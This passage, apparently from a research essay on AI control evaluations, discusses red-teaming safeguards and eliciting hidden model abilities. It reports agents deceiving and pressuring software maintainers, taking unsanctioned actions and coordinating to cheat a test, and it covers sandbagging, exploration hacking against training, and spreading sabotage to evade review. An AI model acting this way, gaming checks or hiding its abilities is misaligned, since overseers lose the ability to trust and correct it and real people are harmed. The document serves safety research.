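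The bias also reverses when the blue team chooses. If it tries 20 versions of its safeguards, each of which truly lets half of all attacks through, the best version will appear to let through only about 29%. Blue teams therefore need fresh tasks even more than red teams do, because their lucky results make a system look safer than it is.

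## Plans written by people and plans written by models

A red team that compares 20 candidate policies can get them from people, models, or both. In human planning, people write the strategy and the model carries it out. In model planning, the red team gives the model a goal, and the model works out how to achieve it. In mixed planning, models propose strategies, and people choose among them and improve them.

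A strong attack strategy can be a poor choice for a particular model if the model can't carry it out reliably. Suppose people write a ten-step plan that does 80 units of harm at the invented company if every step works, and nothing otherwise. The model gets each step right 90% of the time, so the plan works 35% of the time and does 28 units of harm on average. The model's own plan has six steps and does 45 units of harm if they all work. It gets each of these steps right 97% of the time, so this plan works 83% of the time and does about 37 units of harm on average.

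The model's own plan does more harm on average, but it can never reach the 50 units at which the company suffers serious damage. The human plan reaches that threshold about one month in three. Which attacker is stronger therefore depends on the risk metric. Evaluators can also distort the measurement by doing the hard parts of the human plan themselves. The plan then works every time, and they credit the model with 80 units of harm, though it averages 28 when it carries out the plan alone.

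### What human planners know and what they cost

People can draw on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which checks the staff skip when busy. They also cost more than most agents and differ greatly from one another.

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. They gave several AI agents the same task and scored every finding for severity and technical difficulty. They built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which uses a supervising model to assign jobs to helper models. The other two in the table are existing agents that ran on the same GPT-5 model as one version of ARTEMIS.

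| Tester | Score |
|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 95.2 |
| Median professional | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 |

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS outscored five of the ten professionals, Codex outscored two, and CyAgent outscored none. A red team using only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse at this work than any professional, even though much of the difference came from the software around the model.

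A professional cost about $60 an hour. ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with the stronger mix of models, which came close to matching the best person. The ARTEMIS figures leave out the cost of the researcher who watched the agents the whole time. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so the scores are weak evidence of who would have been better at avoiding detection.

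The professionals found 49 different weaknesses. Most people found the same two, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. If a red team hires a single expert, the weaknesses it finds will reflect that person's habits as well as their expertise.

Suppose any one planner has a 20% chance of thinking of a certain attack. If ten people think independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 89%. Ten plans from the same model may share blind spots, and if they either all include the attack or all miss it, the chance stays at 20%. Real models presumably fall in between, and a red team can increase the variety by using different models and instructions.

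Much of the advantage that crowds of people have had probably comes from their size. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human contestants as a group succeeded in all 29 scenarios that an automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. Many people tried each scenario independently, but the search had only one run at each. Of the three people who attempted all the scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

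### Strategies that suit a model

Redwood Research argues that a model may do worse by imitating people than by following a strategy suited to its own abilities. Its example is RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human testers did. A person writing a plan for such an agent would probably leave out most of those checks.

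Lin and colleagues found that the professionals and ARTEMIS each succeeded where the other failed. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed because it handled such interfaces badly. But the professionals gave up on an old server that their browsers refused to open, while both versions of ARTEMIS got into it without a browser. If the professionals had written the agent's plan, they would have sent it towards the graphical interface and away from the old server.

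I expect a larger mismatch in distributed sabotage. Someone planning harm across 1,000 tasks will probably write a general rule, since few people would want to make 1,000 separate decisions. A model can consider each task separately and choose an action that suits it. A test that makes the model follow the human rule would miss any additional harm the model could do by deciding task by task.

Redwood also suggests that human plans could remain good enough until models are far better than people, because a person can spend a week on an action that an agent produces in five minutes. Spending that long is easier in a concentrated attack, where the week goes into one action. At a week per action, 50 small actions would take one person almost a year.

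### Deceptive plans that nobody wrote

In July 2026, agents made long deceptive plans that no person had written. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given them a security challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

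In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, pressured them using invented identities, and tried to hide what it had done when someone objected. A timeline in AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers about a day and a half. The attempt failed because a maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

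The agent was trying to finish the task AISI had set, not to sabotage anything, and it appears to have mistaken the software project for part of the challenge. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Faulty instructions in some runs also led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its intended limits, but agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

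Outside experts drew different lessons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when these looked useful. A red team doesn't have to decide who is right, because a control evaluation already assumes the model has hostile goals. Its main interest is that an agent worked out a series of deceptive steps by itself and changed them when it met resistance.

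The incident is much weaker evidence that models are good at planning deception. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, which failed. But evaluators can no longer justify testing only human-written plans by saying that models don't make deceptive plans of their own.

Agents at OpenAI had planned together earlier the same month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a security test. They ran joint projects over several days, and one agent with a larger budget directed a significant part of the work. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

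The agents were trying to pass the test, and the investigators found few signs that they wanted to deceive people. But the agents coordinated a good deal without anyone asking them to, although they did so in messages that investigators could later read. This makes it seem less pessimistic for control evaluations to assume that a hostile model coordinates with its copies. A red team that scripts a single agent would not see this coordination.

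Both cases also show a risk of letting models plan in a test. A model told to do harm may find it easier to fool the scoring than the safeguards, and its score then overstates the threat. It may also spend its whole budget trying to fool the scoring and never seriously attack the safeguards, so the result understates the threat. Someone has to read what the model did before counting the result.

### Long tasks and larger budgets

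AISI also tests how far agents can get through long sequences of steps on their own. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks with no active defence, where the agent starts with some access. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

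AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step range. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's shorter security tasks became solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

The best models appear much more capable with a larger token budget. At 80% reliability, they could complete tasks that take an expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a red team that keeps its old limit will underestimate each new model's ability by more than the last.

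Extra tokens may improve a sabotage plan less than these figures suggest. AISI found that they help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a set of health questions, where checking is harder, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. An attacker can usually test whether its code runs, but it often can't test whether a reviewer will notice the harm. A larger budget would then improve the attacker's ability to do harm more than its ability to hide it.

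Human planners also improve when they have more time. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) judges that on most of today's tasks, agents' results level off sooner than people's as spending rises. If that holds for attack planning, a model will usually do better than a person on a budget of $100 but may do worse at $10,000. Evaluators should therefore compare the two at more than one budget.

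### When people and models share the work

Some figures seem to show that mixing human and automated work makes an attack weaker than automation alone. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 1,674 people who attempted 30 challenges against protected language models on a platform that their company runs. For each person and challenge, they recorded whether the person worked by hand or used automation. The success rate was 47.6% for manual work, 76.9% for pure automation and 63.1% for a mixture.

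These groups are hard to compare. People chose their own methods, and someone who fails by hand is more likely to try automation afterwards, so the mixed group probably contains many of the harder cases. Automated sessions also averaged about 470 attempts, compared with 8 in manual ones. Since users set up the automation, people probably supplied many of the ideas in both groups. The study is better evidence for the value of persistence than for the quality of machine-made plans.

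*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) offers a more direct comparison because it tested the same automated system with different sets of attack ideas. The success rate was 75% with ideas from people and 78% with ideas the system proposed itself. With both sets combined, it was 82% according to the paper's table and 86% according to its text. The two sets evidently overlapped a lot, but each contained some ideas that the other lacked.

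People can also help a model a great deal by giving it hints. Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the agent hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once. They conclude that the agent had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. They made only one attempt at each level of hint, so luck may have affected the details. Still, a red team could run a similar test with little effort by giving the model a short human hint when its own plan fails and checking whether it then does much more harm.

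A hint can be too rigid, especially when people build it into the software. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system that a model can use to attack networks of several machines. A model using it succeeded on 37 of 40 test networks, while the same model succeeded on only 3 with the best earlier system, which relied on prompts written by experts. Yet when Lin and colleagues tried Incalmo on the university network, with a different model, it stalled early and found nothing. They blame its fixed sequence of tasks.

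Models can also improve a human draft by revising it many times. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, compared a hand-written prompt meant to induce sandbagging with versions that another model revised for up to ten rounds, using the results of each round. On arithmetic questions, three models scored 94–100% with the hand-written prompt and 4–27% with the revised ones. The revisions didn't help on programming tasks with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 86.6% with both.

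The experiment shows that a red team can badly underestimate an effect if it writes one prompt, sees no change and stops. It is not a fair comparison of people and models, because the hand-written version was one simple prompt that nobody revised, and a person with ten rounds of feedback might have done much better. The instructions told the revising model what kinds of argument to use, so people supplied part of its strategy. The models were also old by 2026.

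Even when a model does all the planning, people write its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had a model rewrite five real sets of instructions in 45 versions. They used these versions to produce 22,500 attacks against five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not.

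The examples and definitions came from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways, so I wouldn't advise a red team to delete its definitions. The attempts were also to obtain harmful text, which is far simpler than a month of sabotage. But the wording made enough difference that a red team should give its planner several sets of instructions, written by different people, and report those instructions with the result.

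People then have to choose among the plans, and they may reject a good one because it looks strange, which removes the strategies that suit a model better than a person. They may also keep a plan that the model would never have picked, which overstates the threat. Running the plans is a better way to choose than reading them, as long as the final measurement uses tasks that played no part in the choice.

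A model that chooses which plans to run might rank its own above better ones written by people. A red team can check for this by also running a few plans that the model ranked low.

### Which attacker is stronger, and for how long

Whether people or models make stronger attackers probably depends mostly on feedback. On a cyber range, the agent can see whether a step worked, and knowing many established techniques helps a lot. In research, the agent has to choose which idea to pursue before it has much evidence. In planning distributed sabotage, working out how to carry out each action is like working on a cyber range, while inventing a pattern that reviewers won't recognise is more like research.

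I therefore expect human planners to contribute most where the attack depends on how an organisation reacts, or where the attacker learns nothing until someone catches it. Model planners should be stronger where an agent can check its progress, or where the plan has to account for far more tasks than a person could read. Mixed planning seems the best default for a red team that can use only one method. The team should collect the model's proposals before showing the model any human ones, because it may copy an example it has seen.

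Red teams will move towards automation in any case because it costs less. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a person sets the direction of the exercise and an agent runs it. The paper cites a benchmark of 70 challenges on which leading models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult ones. Automation lets a red team try far more plans, but these may be thousands of variations of one idea.

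A red team with the resources to use several methods can compare their results to see how much the model's planning limits the harm it does. Suppose the company's threshold is 50 units of harm, and the model does 20 with its own plan and 60 with a human one, carrying out every step itself both times. The model's own attack stays below the threshold only because the model plans badly. If the company approves the deployment based on the 20 units, it is relying on a weakness that the next model may not have.

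This weakness may not last long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing about sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The Mythos version that completed both ranges was a later version of a model AISI had already tested, so a company may need to repeat the comparison even when the model's name stays the same.

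## Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. A model that does 20 units of harm with its own plan may be incapable of more, or it may be capable of 60 but have refused part of the task, lacked a tool or held back on purpose. Evaluators can't treat the 20 units as a limit until they have done elicitation.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts an ability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it could not include a French dictionary, because that would supply the ability. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt might work. A control evaluation needs a broader definition, because if the real agent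 would have the dictionary at work, the test attacker should have it too.

### Why a model may attack badly

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may decline to play the attacker. Evaluators can see a refusal, but harm aversion is harder to notice because the model agrees to attack and then picks mild actions. Redwood Research warns that this aversion may emerge even in models trained only to be helpful. Models also learn from human writing, so a model asked to get past an automated check may produce what a person would write instead of working out what would succeed.

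Other causes are outside the model, such as a small token budget or the kind of software that limited some of the GPT-5 agents in the university network test.

Sandbagging differs from all of these because it is deliberate, so it may appear only where a high score would matter. Redwood calls underperformance "concentrated" if it occurs in the evaluation but rarely in ordinary training. Harm aversion is probably not concentrated. A developer who mixes some dangerous tasks into training will see it there and train it away. But the same training might not change a model that holds back only on the few tasks that decide whether the company deploys it.

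Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes hiding an ability from deliberately failing to learn one. Hiding is the main concern in a control evaluation, because a model can't attack with a skill it never learned.

### Prompting a model that doesn't refuse

The method that takes the least effort starts with a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. The red team gives it tools and tries different prompts. This method deals with refusals, most harm aversion and poor tools, and developers can reuse the same version for many evaluations.

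OpenAI built such a version of gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights, which anyone could then retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, rewarded the model for answering requests that it normally refused. It came to refuse almost none of them and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser. The released model had scored 0 on one set of questions because it refused them all, so its score didn't show how well it could answer them. The retrained model scored above 20%, which is roughly the expert level.

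Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained two sandbagging models to stop refusing. The refusals disappeared, but neither model's hidden ability came back, and most of their scores fell.

A developer who relies on prompting therefore has to argue separately that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood suggests three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out that sandbagging would help it, its scores continue the trend of earlier models, and it doesn't fail easy tasks while passing hard ones. Models could barely reason about such deception when Redwood wrote, but that is no longer true. The other two kinds of evidence remain useful where evaluators can predict how well a model should score, but few people could predict how good a new model should be at spreading harm over 1,000 tasks.

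A sandbagging model's low scores may also look odd if it holds back on only a few tasks, but holding back on many means working against a whole company of engineers who are trying to improve it.

### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators train the model to reproduce examples of good work, called demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this the most widely used way to recover a hidden ability.

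To test whether a method draws out a model's full ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the ability without the password, and compared the models' performance with their performance when given the password.

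On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem usually restored ability on the others too, even when each kind had its own password. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked afterwards, but training still unlocked them.

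The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed well below their true level, no matter how many examples they were trained on. According to Redwood, this training guarantees performance only up to the level of the examples or the model's capacity to imitate them, whichever is lower. A model that plays chess like a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' games may already have been better than a grandmaster. A red team that writes its own demonstrations therefore needs to be at least as good at sabotage as the model, and it usually can't show that it is.

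*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities from locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities in that comparison, but "steering", which changes signals inside the model as it runs, failed. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

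Le and colleagues partly overturned the earlier conclusion about steering. They set selected internal signals to the values seen when the model answers honestly. In eleven locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, with no retraining. On programming, it worked well for three specialised models but was fragile for a general one. The method needs honest runs for comparison, which the password supplied in most of these tests. If a model had started sandbagging by itself, evaluators would first have to find cases in which they knew it was trying.

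### Rewarding successful attempts

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, only a way to score results. The model tries many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This can uncover strategies that no person would have demonstrated, so it is the best remedy for a model that imitates people. Training on human examples may make the imitation worse.

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Greenblatt and colleagues used it on "locked" models, which hid their ability by imitating a weaker model. It restored most of the hidden ability on programming and code-review tasks, where the locked models sometimes succeeded by luck. It recovered much less on difficult mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that the locked models almost never got an answer right. Adding demonstrations of middling quality often led to high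 scores in fewer training steps.

A model could deliberately cause the same failure by avoiding good attempts, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

Heavy elicitation sometimes adds little, as OpenAI found in its work on cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on 264 security challenges, and its score on separate professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. They also tried demonstrations from a stronger model and had gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. In simulated networks that required a series of steps, every version scored 0% unless it received hints.

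The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mismanaged its time, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. It had a web browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of its runs. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through tasks, and a little more training aimed at security couldn't fix such general weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still not have drawn out the model's full ability, because their training set was small and their tools were simple. The result of zero also can't be applied to later models, since the best ones in 2026 completed much longer simulated attacks.

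### The argument that training removes sandbagging

Redwood's case for training assumes that a model that would hold back in the test also holds back on the training tasks, that holding back lowers its training score, and that training removes behaviour that lowers the score. If all three assumptions are true, the model's result after training should be close to the most it would do in deployment.

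Evaluators usually support the premise about the training tasks by splitting the tasks at random. If the set is large, a model that sandbags on a noticeable share of the tasks will do so in both halves. But dangerous tasks are scarce. Redwood gives a hypothetical example with ten of them, five for training and five for testing, and a model that sandbags only on the one about colluding with other models. Half of all random splits put that task in the test set, so the model is never trained on it.

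Evaluators may also make the training and test sets different on purpose, because training directly on the test task may teach the model a skill it never had. But the further apart the sets are, the more easily a model can behave differently on each. A model may even be able to tell its own writing from somebody else's, and so copy good demonstrations in training yet hold back when it works alone. Redwood suggests mixing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind comes next.

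A model that holds back will score lower only if the people who judge or demonstrate the work can tell an excellent result from a decent one. If they can't, training will reward whatever impresses them. A red team has an easier time than a team trying to elicit good research, because it can run an attack and measure how much harm got past the safeguards. But if the scoring misses some kinds of harm, the model's score won't drop when it never attempts them.

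Redwood expects training to remove sandbagging quickly because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples. But rare sandbagging barely changes the average score, so training does little to remove it. A model that sandbagged on one training task in 500 might keep doing so, and one task may be enough for a concentrated attack.

Training may also fail to elicit some abilities. For example, a model that can learn on the job for a month may have acquired that skill as a by-product of training on tasks that last days. If developers can't train month-long learning directly, they may not be able to elicit it directly either. Redwood also considers models that interfere with their own training, but thinks this would probably take highly advanced abilities.

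Experiments with locked models mainly test whether training removes sandbagging that occurs during that training. They provide much less evidence about which tasks a real model would sandbag on, because researchers chose the tasks for the locked models. They also can't measure whether training recovers an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

### A blind test with five models

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, staged a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless a password was present. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. The second team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks, without knowing how the first team had made them.

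In the first round, the investigators had 160 hours of work and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified one of the five models correctly. They gave each honest model a probability of more than 90% of sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for deployment was Cedar, which sandbagged on many tasks. The rules encouraged extreme answers, which probably inflated the percentages. Still, one of the honest models they misjudged was a padded copy of a small model they already knew to be honest.

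Prompting misled them the most. Some prompts raised the honest models' scores by more than they raised Cedar's, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes helped.

In the second round, the investigators had 80 more hours and could train the models. For each task, they trained on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the investigators identified it. They also cleared one of the honest models, which brought the total to two out of five.

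The total rose by only one because the investigators dropped a correct suspicion. Oak, the other sandbagger, held back only on security challenges. The investigators had no time to train on those challenges, so they trained Oak on other tasks. When its performance on the challenges didn't improve, they lowered their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved security challenge, and its score on the security challenges rose by about 35 percentage points. This is the clearest experimental support for the objection to Redwood's premise about training tasks, which is that a model that sandbags narrowly can keep doing so after training on everything else.

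The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so more than half of the gain didn't come from the ability it had been trained to hide. Training on one example also helped honest models. One gained 10 points on science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always replied the same way and they could repeat the moves in the example. A red team that trains against a monitor that always responds identically could similarly mistake one memorised gap for a general skill.

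These false positives matter less in a control evaluation than they did in the contest. Someone investigating whether a developer's model is deceptive must not accuse an honest one, but a red team only needs an attack at least as strong as the model's own. It doesn't have to find out why the attack was weak before. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that, for now, developers remove possible sandbagging by training on the evaluation task rather than rely on detecting it.

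The experiment was small, with ten models, including five from a practice game, and a single team of investigators. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues caution that a locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

### Models that resist reinforcement learning

The locked models of 2024 imitated a weaker model and had no strategy for getting through training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) made models with such a strategy from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden abilities.

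| Task | Version of the model | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast code for graphics chips | Told to underperform | Recovered within 100 steps |
| Writing fast code for graphics chips | Trained to underperform | Still well below normal after 500 steps |
| Biology questions | Less resistant version | Rose from 25% to over 50% |
| Biology questions | More resistant version | No improvement |
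| General programming | Lightly trained | Rose to two or three times its starting score |
| General programming | Heavily trained | Almost no improvement |

On general programming, the original model passed about 65% of the checks and the heavily trained one about 20%. The heavily trained model still scored normally on programming tasks where it had no cue to hold back, so it had not lost the ability. In another biology test, where the model had a search tool, its accuracy fell during training on the questions where it was hiding its ability and rose on the rest. An evaluator who relied on reinforcement learning alone would have concluded that these models could do no better.

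Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly undid the resistance. In the biology test with the search tool, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%, matching a model that had never held back. On general programming, the lightly trained model recovered after about 80 steps and the heavily trained one after about 100. The programming examples came from a smaller model and were filtered for quality, so they didn't have to come from a model stronger than the one being trained. But Jang and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as a sanity check, because evaluators often won't have good examples of the task in the cases people worry about.

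They also found that resistance was harder on programming tasks than on multiple-choice questions. A program can pass some checks and fail others, so even poor attempts differ in score and give training something to reinforce. Other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues gave partial credit on the same tasks they had previously scored as right or wrong, and found that this sped up training somewhat but changed little else.

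The researchers had trained these models to resist training, so they separately tested whether leading models would do so unprompted. The models rarely did when told only that they were in training. When they were also given a motive and a suggested strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45, although most models' reasoning showed ordinary sandbagging more often than an attempt to influence training. In another test, twelve models found the information in files while they worked. A model judging their reasoning classified 18% of runs as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23% when they contained the most. These results don't show that a model could sustain exploration hacking through actual training, and the resistance experiments used only one model family and one training algorithm.

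In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that better withstands fine-tuning. They trained it to review code without reporting flaws that a weaker reviewer would miss. The original model reported 71% of these flaws. The altered one reported none, even after ten rounds of questioning, and only 3% after 64 steps of retraining on ordinary conversation. It continued to withhold most of them through 384 steps, but its resistance broke down at 512, when it reported 40%. Further training made its answers incoherent. Training on a weaker model's attempts at the same task was more effective per step and broke down the resistance soon after two steps.

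The retraining also weakened the original model. After the same 64 steps, it reported only 32% of the flaws, down from 71%. Evaluators who reached 40% with the altered model would have ended the sandbagging but measured little more than half of the model's original ability. A red team should therefore run the same training on a model it knows to be honest, to see how much ability the training destroys.

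This model had an unrealistic advantage because Finke and colleagues had trained it against all three of these methods, though it also resisted three others that weren't used in its training. They summarise work by Ryd and colleagues, who recovered almost all the ability of simpler locked models by training them on examples from a weak model, then using reinforcement learning with the weak model scoring the outputs. Finke and colleagues didn't try this on their own model but say it might succeed.

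### Why spread-out harm is harder to elicit

The tasks in these experiments each ended with one answer or a fairly short piece of work. Distributed sabotage at the invented company spans 1,000 tasks, and its success depends on the month's total. Applying the results to this case relies on inference, though experiments support some of the steps.

The reward comes late and may be rare. Suppose harm gets through in 3% of the tasks, for an average of 30 units a month. If the tasks are independent, the total reaches 50 units in about one month out of 2,400. A red team that rewarded the model only for reaching 50 would have just an 8% chance of seeing even one success in 200 simulated months. Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows that when successes are that rare, training has almost nothing to reinforce.

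Rewarding each unit of harm solves this, and the results on partial credit suggest it would also make deliberate resistance harder. It works badly when the harm depends on how flaws combine, because scoring each action separately gives the model no reason to create two flaws that are harmful only together.

Evaluators also can't tell from a monthly total which actions contributed to it. Suppose the total has a standard deviation of about 7 units for unrelated reasons, and a better choice on one task would add half a unit. Evaluators comparing months with and without that choice would need about 3,100 months in all before the difference reached two standard errors. If they could score that task alone, and its score had a standard deviation of half a unit, they would need only 16 runs.

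A general habit is much easier to learn. One that adds 0.02 units per task adds 20 units to the month, and the evaluators would see the difference after a few runs. Training on totals is therefore likely to produce an attacker that does the same thing on every task, even if the model could do more harm by treating each task differently. Reviewers would also find a uniform habit easier to spot. This is an inference from arithmetic rather than an experimental result, and a training method that estimates the value of each step might do better.

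Both problems are worse when attempts are expensive to run. In one of their methods, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. That is affordable when an attempt is one short program. If each attempt were a month of the company's work, or 1,000 tasks, the total would be 32 million tasks.

Demonstrations are the most reliable remedy in the experiments, but they are also the hardest to supply for distributed sabotage. At half an hour per task, one person would need 500 hours to demonstrate one month of tasks. Redwood considers demonstrations impractical for long tasks because they are so hard to obtain from anyone but the model. One example was enough to unlock Cedar and Oak, but it showed a complete solution, whereas a demonstration of one harmful action doesn't show how to vary the next 49.

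Sandbagging is also harder to notice when the harm is spread out than when it comes from a concentrated attack, where the model has to hide a complete success. With distributed sabotage, a model that could do 55 units of harm a month needs to hide only 10 of them to appear safe, which means succeeding in 4.5% of tasks instead of 5.5%. In a test of 400 tasks, the standard error is about one percentage point, so chance alone could easily produce that difference.

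On the other hand, the individual actions may be easier to elicit. Redwood argues that a model can resist reinforcement learning most easily when it already knows the successful action and that action is very different from the alternatives, as with a password. Small harms resemble ordinary mistakes, so a model making varied attempts may stumble on them. The model can still withhold the coordination. Redwood gives the example of a sabotage test in which copies of a model have to follow a common plan without communicating. A model that has thought of such a plan can choose not to follow it, and random variation is very unlikely to produce it. No experiment described here tests whether actions and coordination differ in this way.

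It suggests that a red team should elicit the two separately. It can train the model on single tasks, where scoring is quick and it is practical for people to write examples, and get the plan for the month from human planners or another model. For long tasks, Redwood similarly suggests having trusted models demonstrate the parts they can do and show how to break the work down. The red team can then test the combined attacker on runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks. If harm per task falls sharply as the runs get longer, the safeguards may be getting better at detecting the pattern. The model may also be losing track of the plan, in which case more elicitation could still raise the total harm.

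## Do weak attackers make safeguards look better than they are?

A red team that has not drawn out the model's best attack will measure less harm than the model could do, and the company may give its safeguards the credit. Set out as an argument, this worry has five premises:

1. A passed control evaluation shows only that the safeguards held against the attacker the evaluators used.
2. That attacker was weaker than the model could have been.
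3. The elicitation shortfall is larger for distributed sabotage than for concentrated attacks.
4. Nothing else in the test makes up for the shortfall.
5. Companies base their decisions on the result.

Together these claims imply that companies will deploy agents that could do more harm than the tests indicated, especially by spreading it over many actions. The argument doesn't need the claim about distributed sabotage, because a shortfall in attacker strength matters for concentrated attacks too. The argument would fail if other features of the test reliably compensated for that shortfall.

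### When a pass counts as evidence

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defends the severity principle, under which passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. A pass is no evidence if the claim would have passed whether or not it was true.

The same data can test some claims more severely than others. Suppose the red team measures an average of 30 units of harm a month at the invented company, with a standard error of 5. To judge the claim that this attack policy does less than 40 units, Mayo would ask how often the evaluators would have measured more than 30 if the true figure were 40. They would have done so about 98% of the time, so the claim has passed a severe test. For the claim that the policy does less than 32 units, the figure is only 66%, which makes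 the test weak. But the company wants to know whether any attack by this model could reach 50 units. To judge that, it needs to know how likely the red team was to find such an attack if one existed, which the standard error doesn't measure.

By Bayes' rule, a pass is stronger evidence that safeguards are sound when the red team is more likely to find a serious flaw if one exists. Suppose the evaluators start at even odds that the safeguards have a serious flaw, and safeguards without one always pass. If the red team would find such a flaw 30% of the time, flawed safeguards pass 70% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the safeguards are sound from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%. If the red team would find the flaw 90% of the time, a pass raises it to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%.

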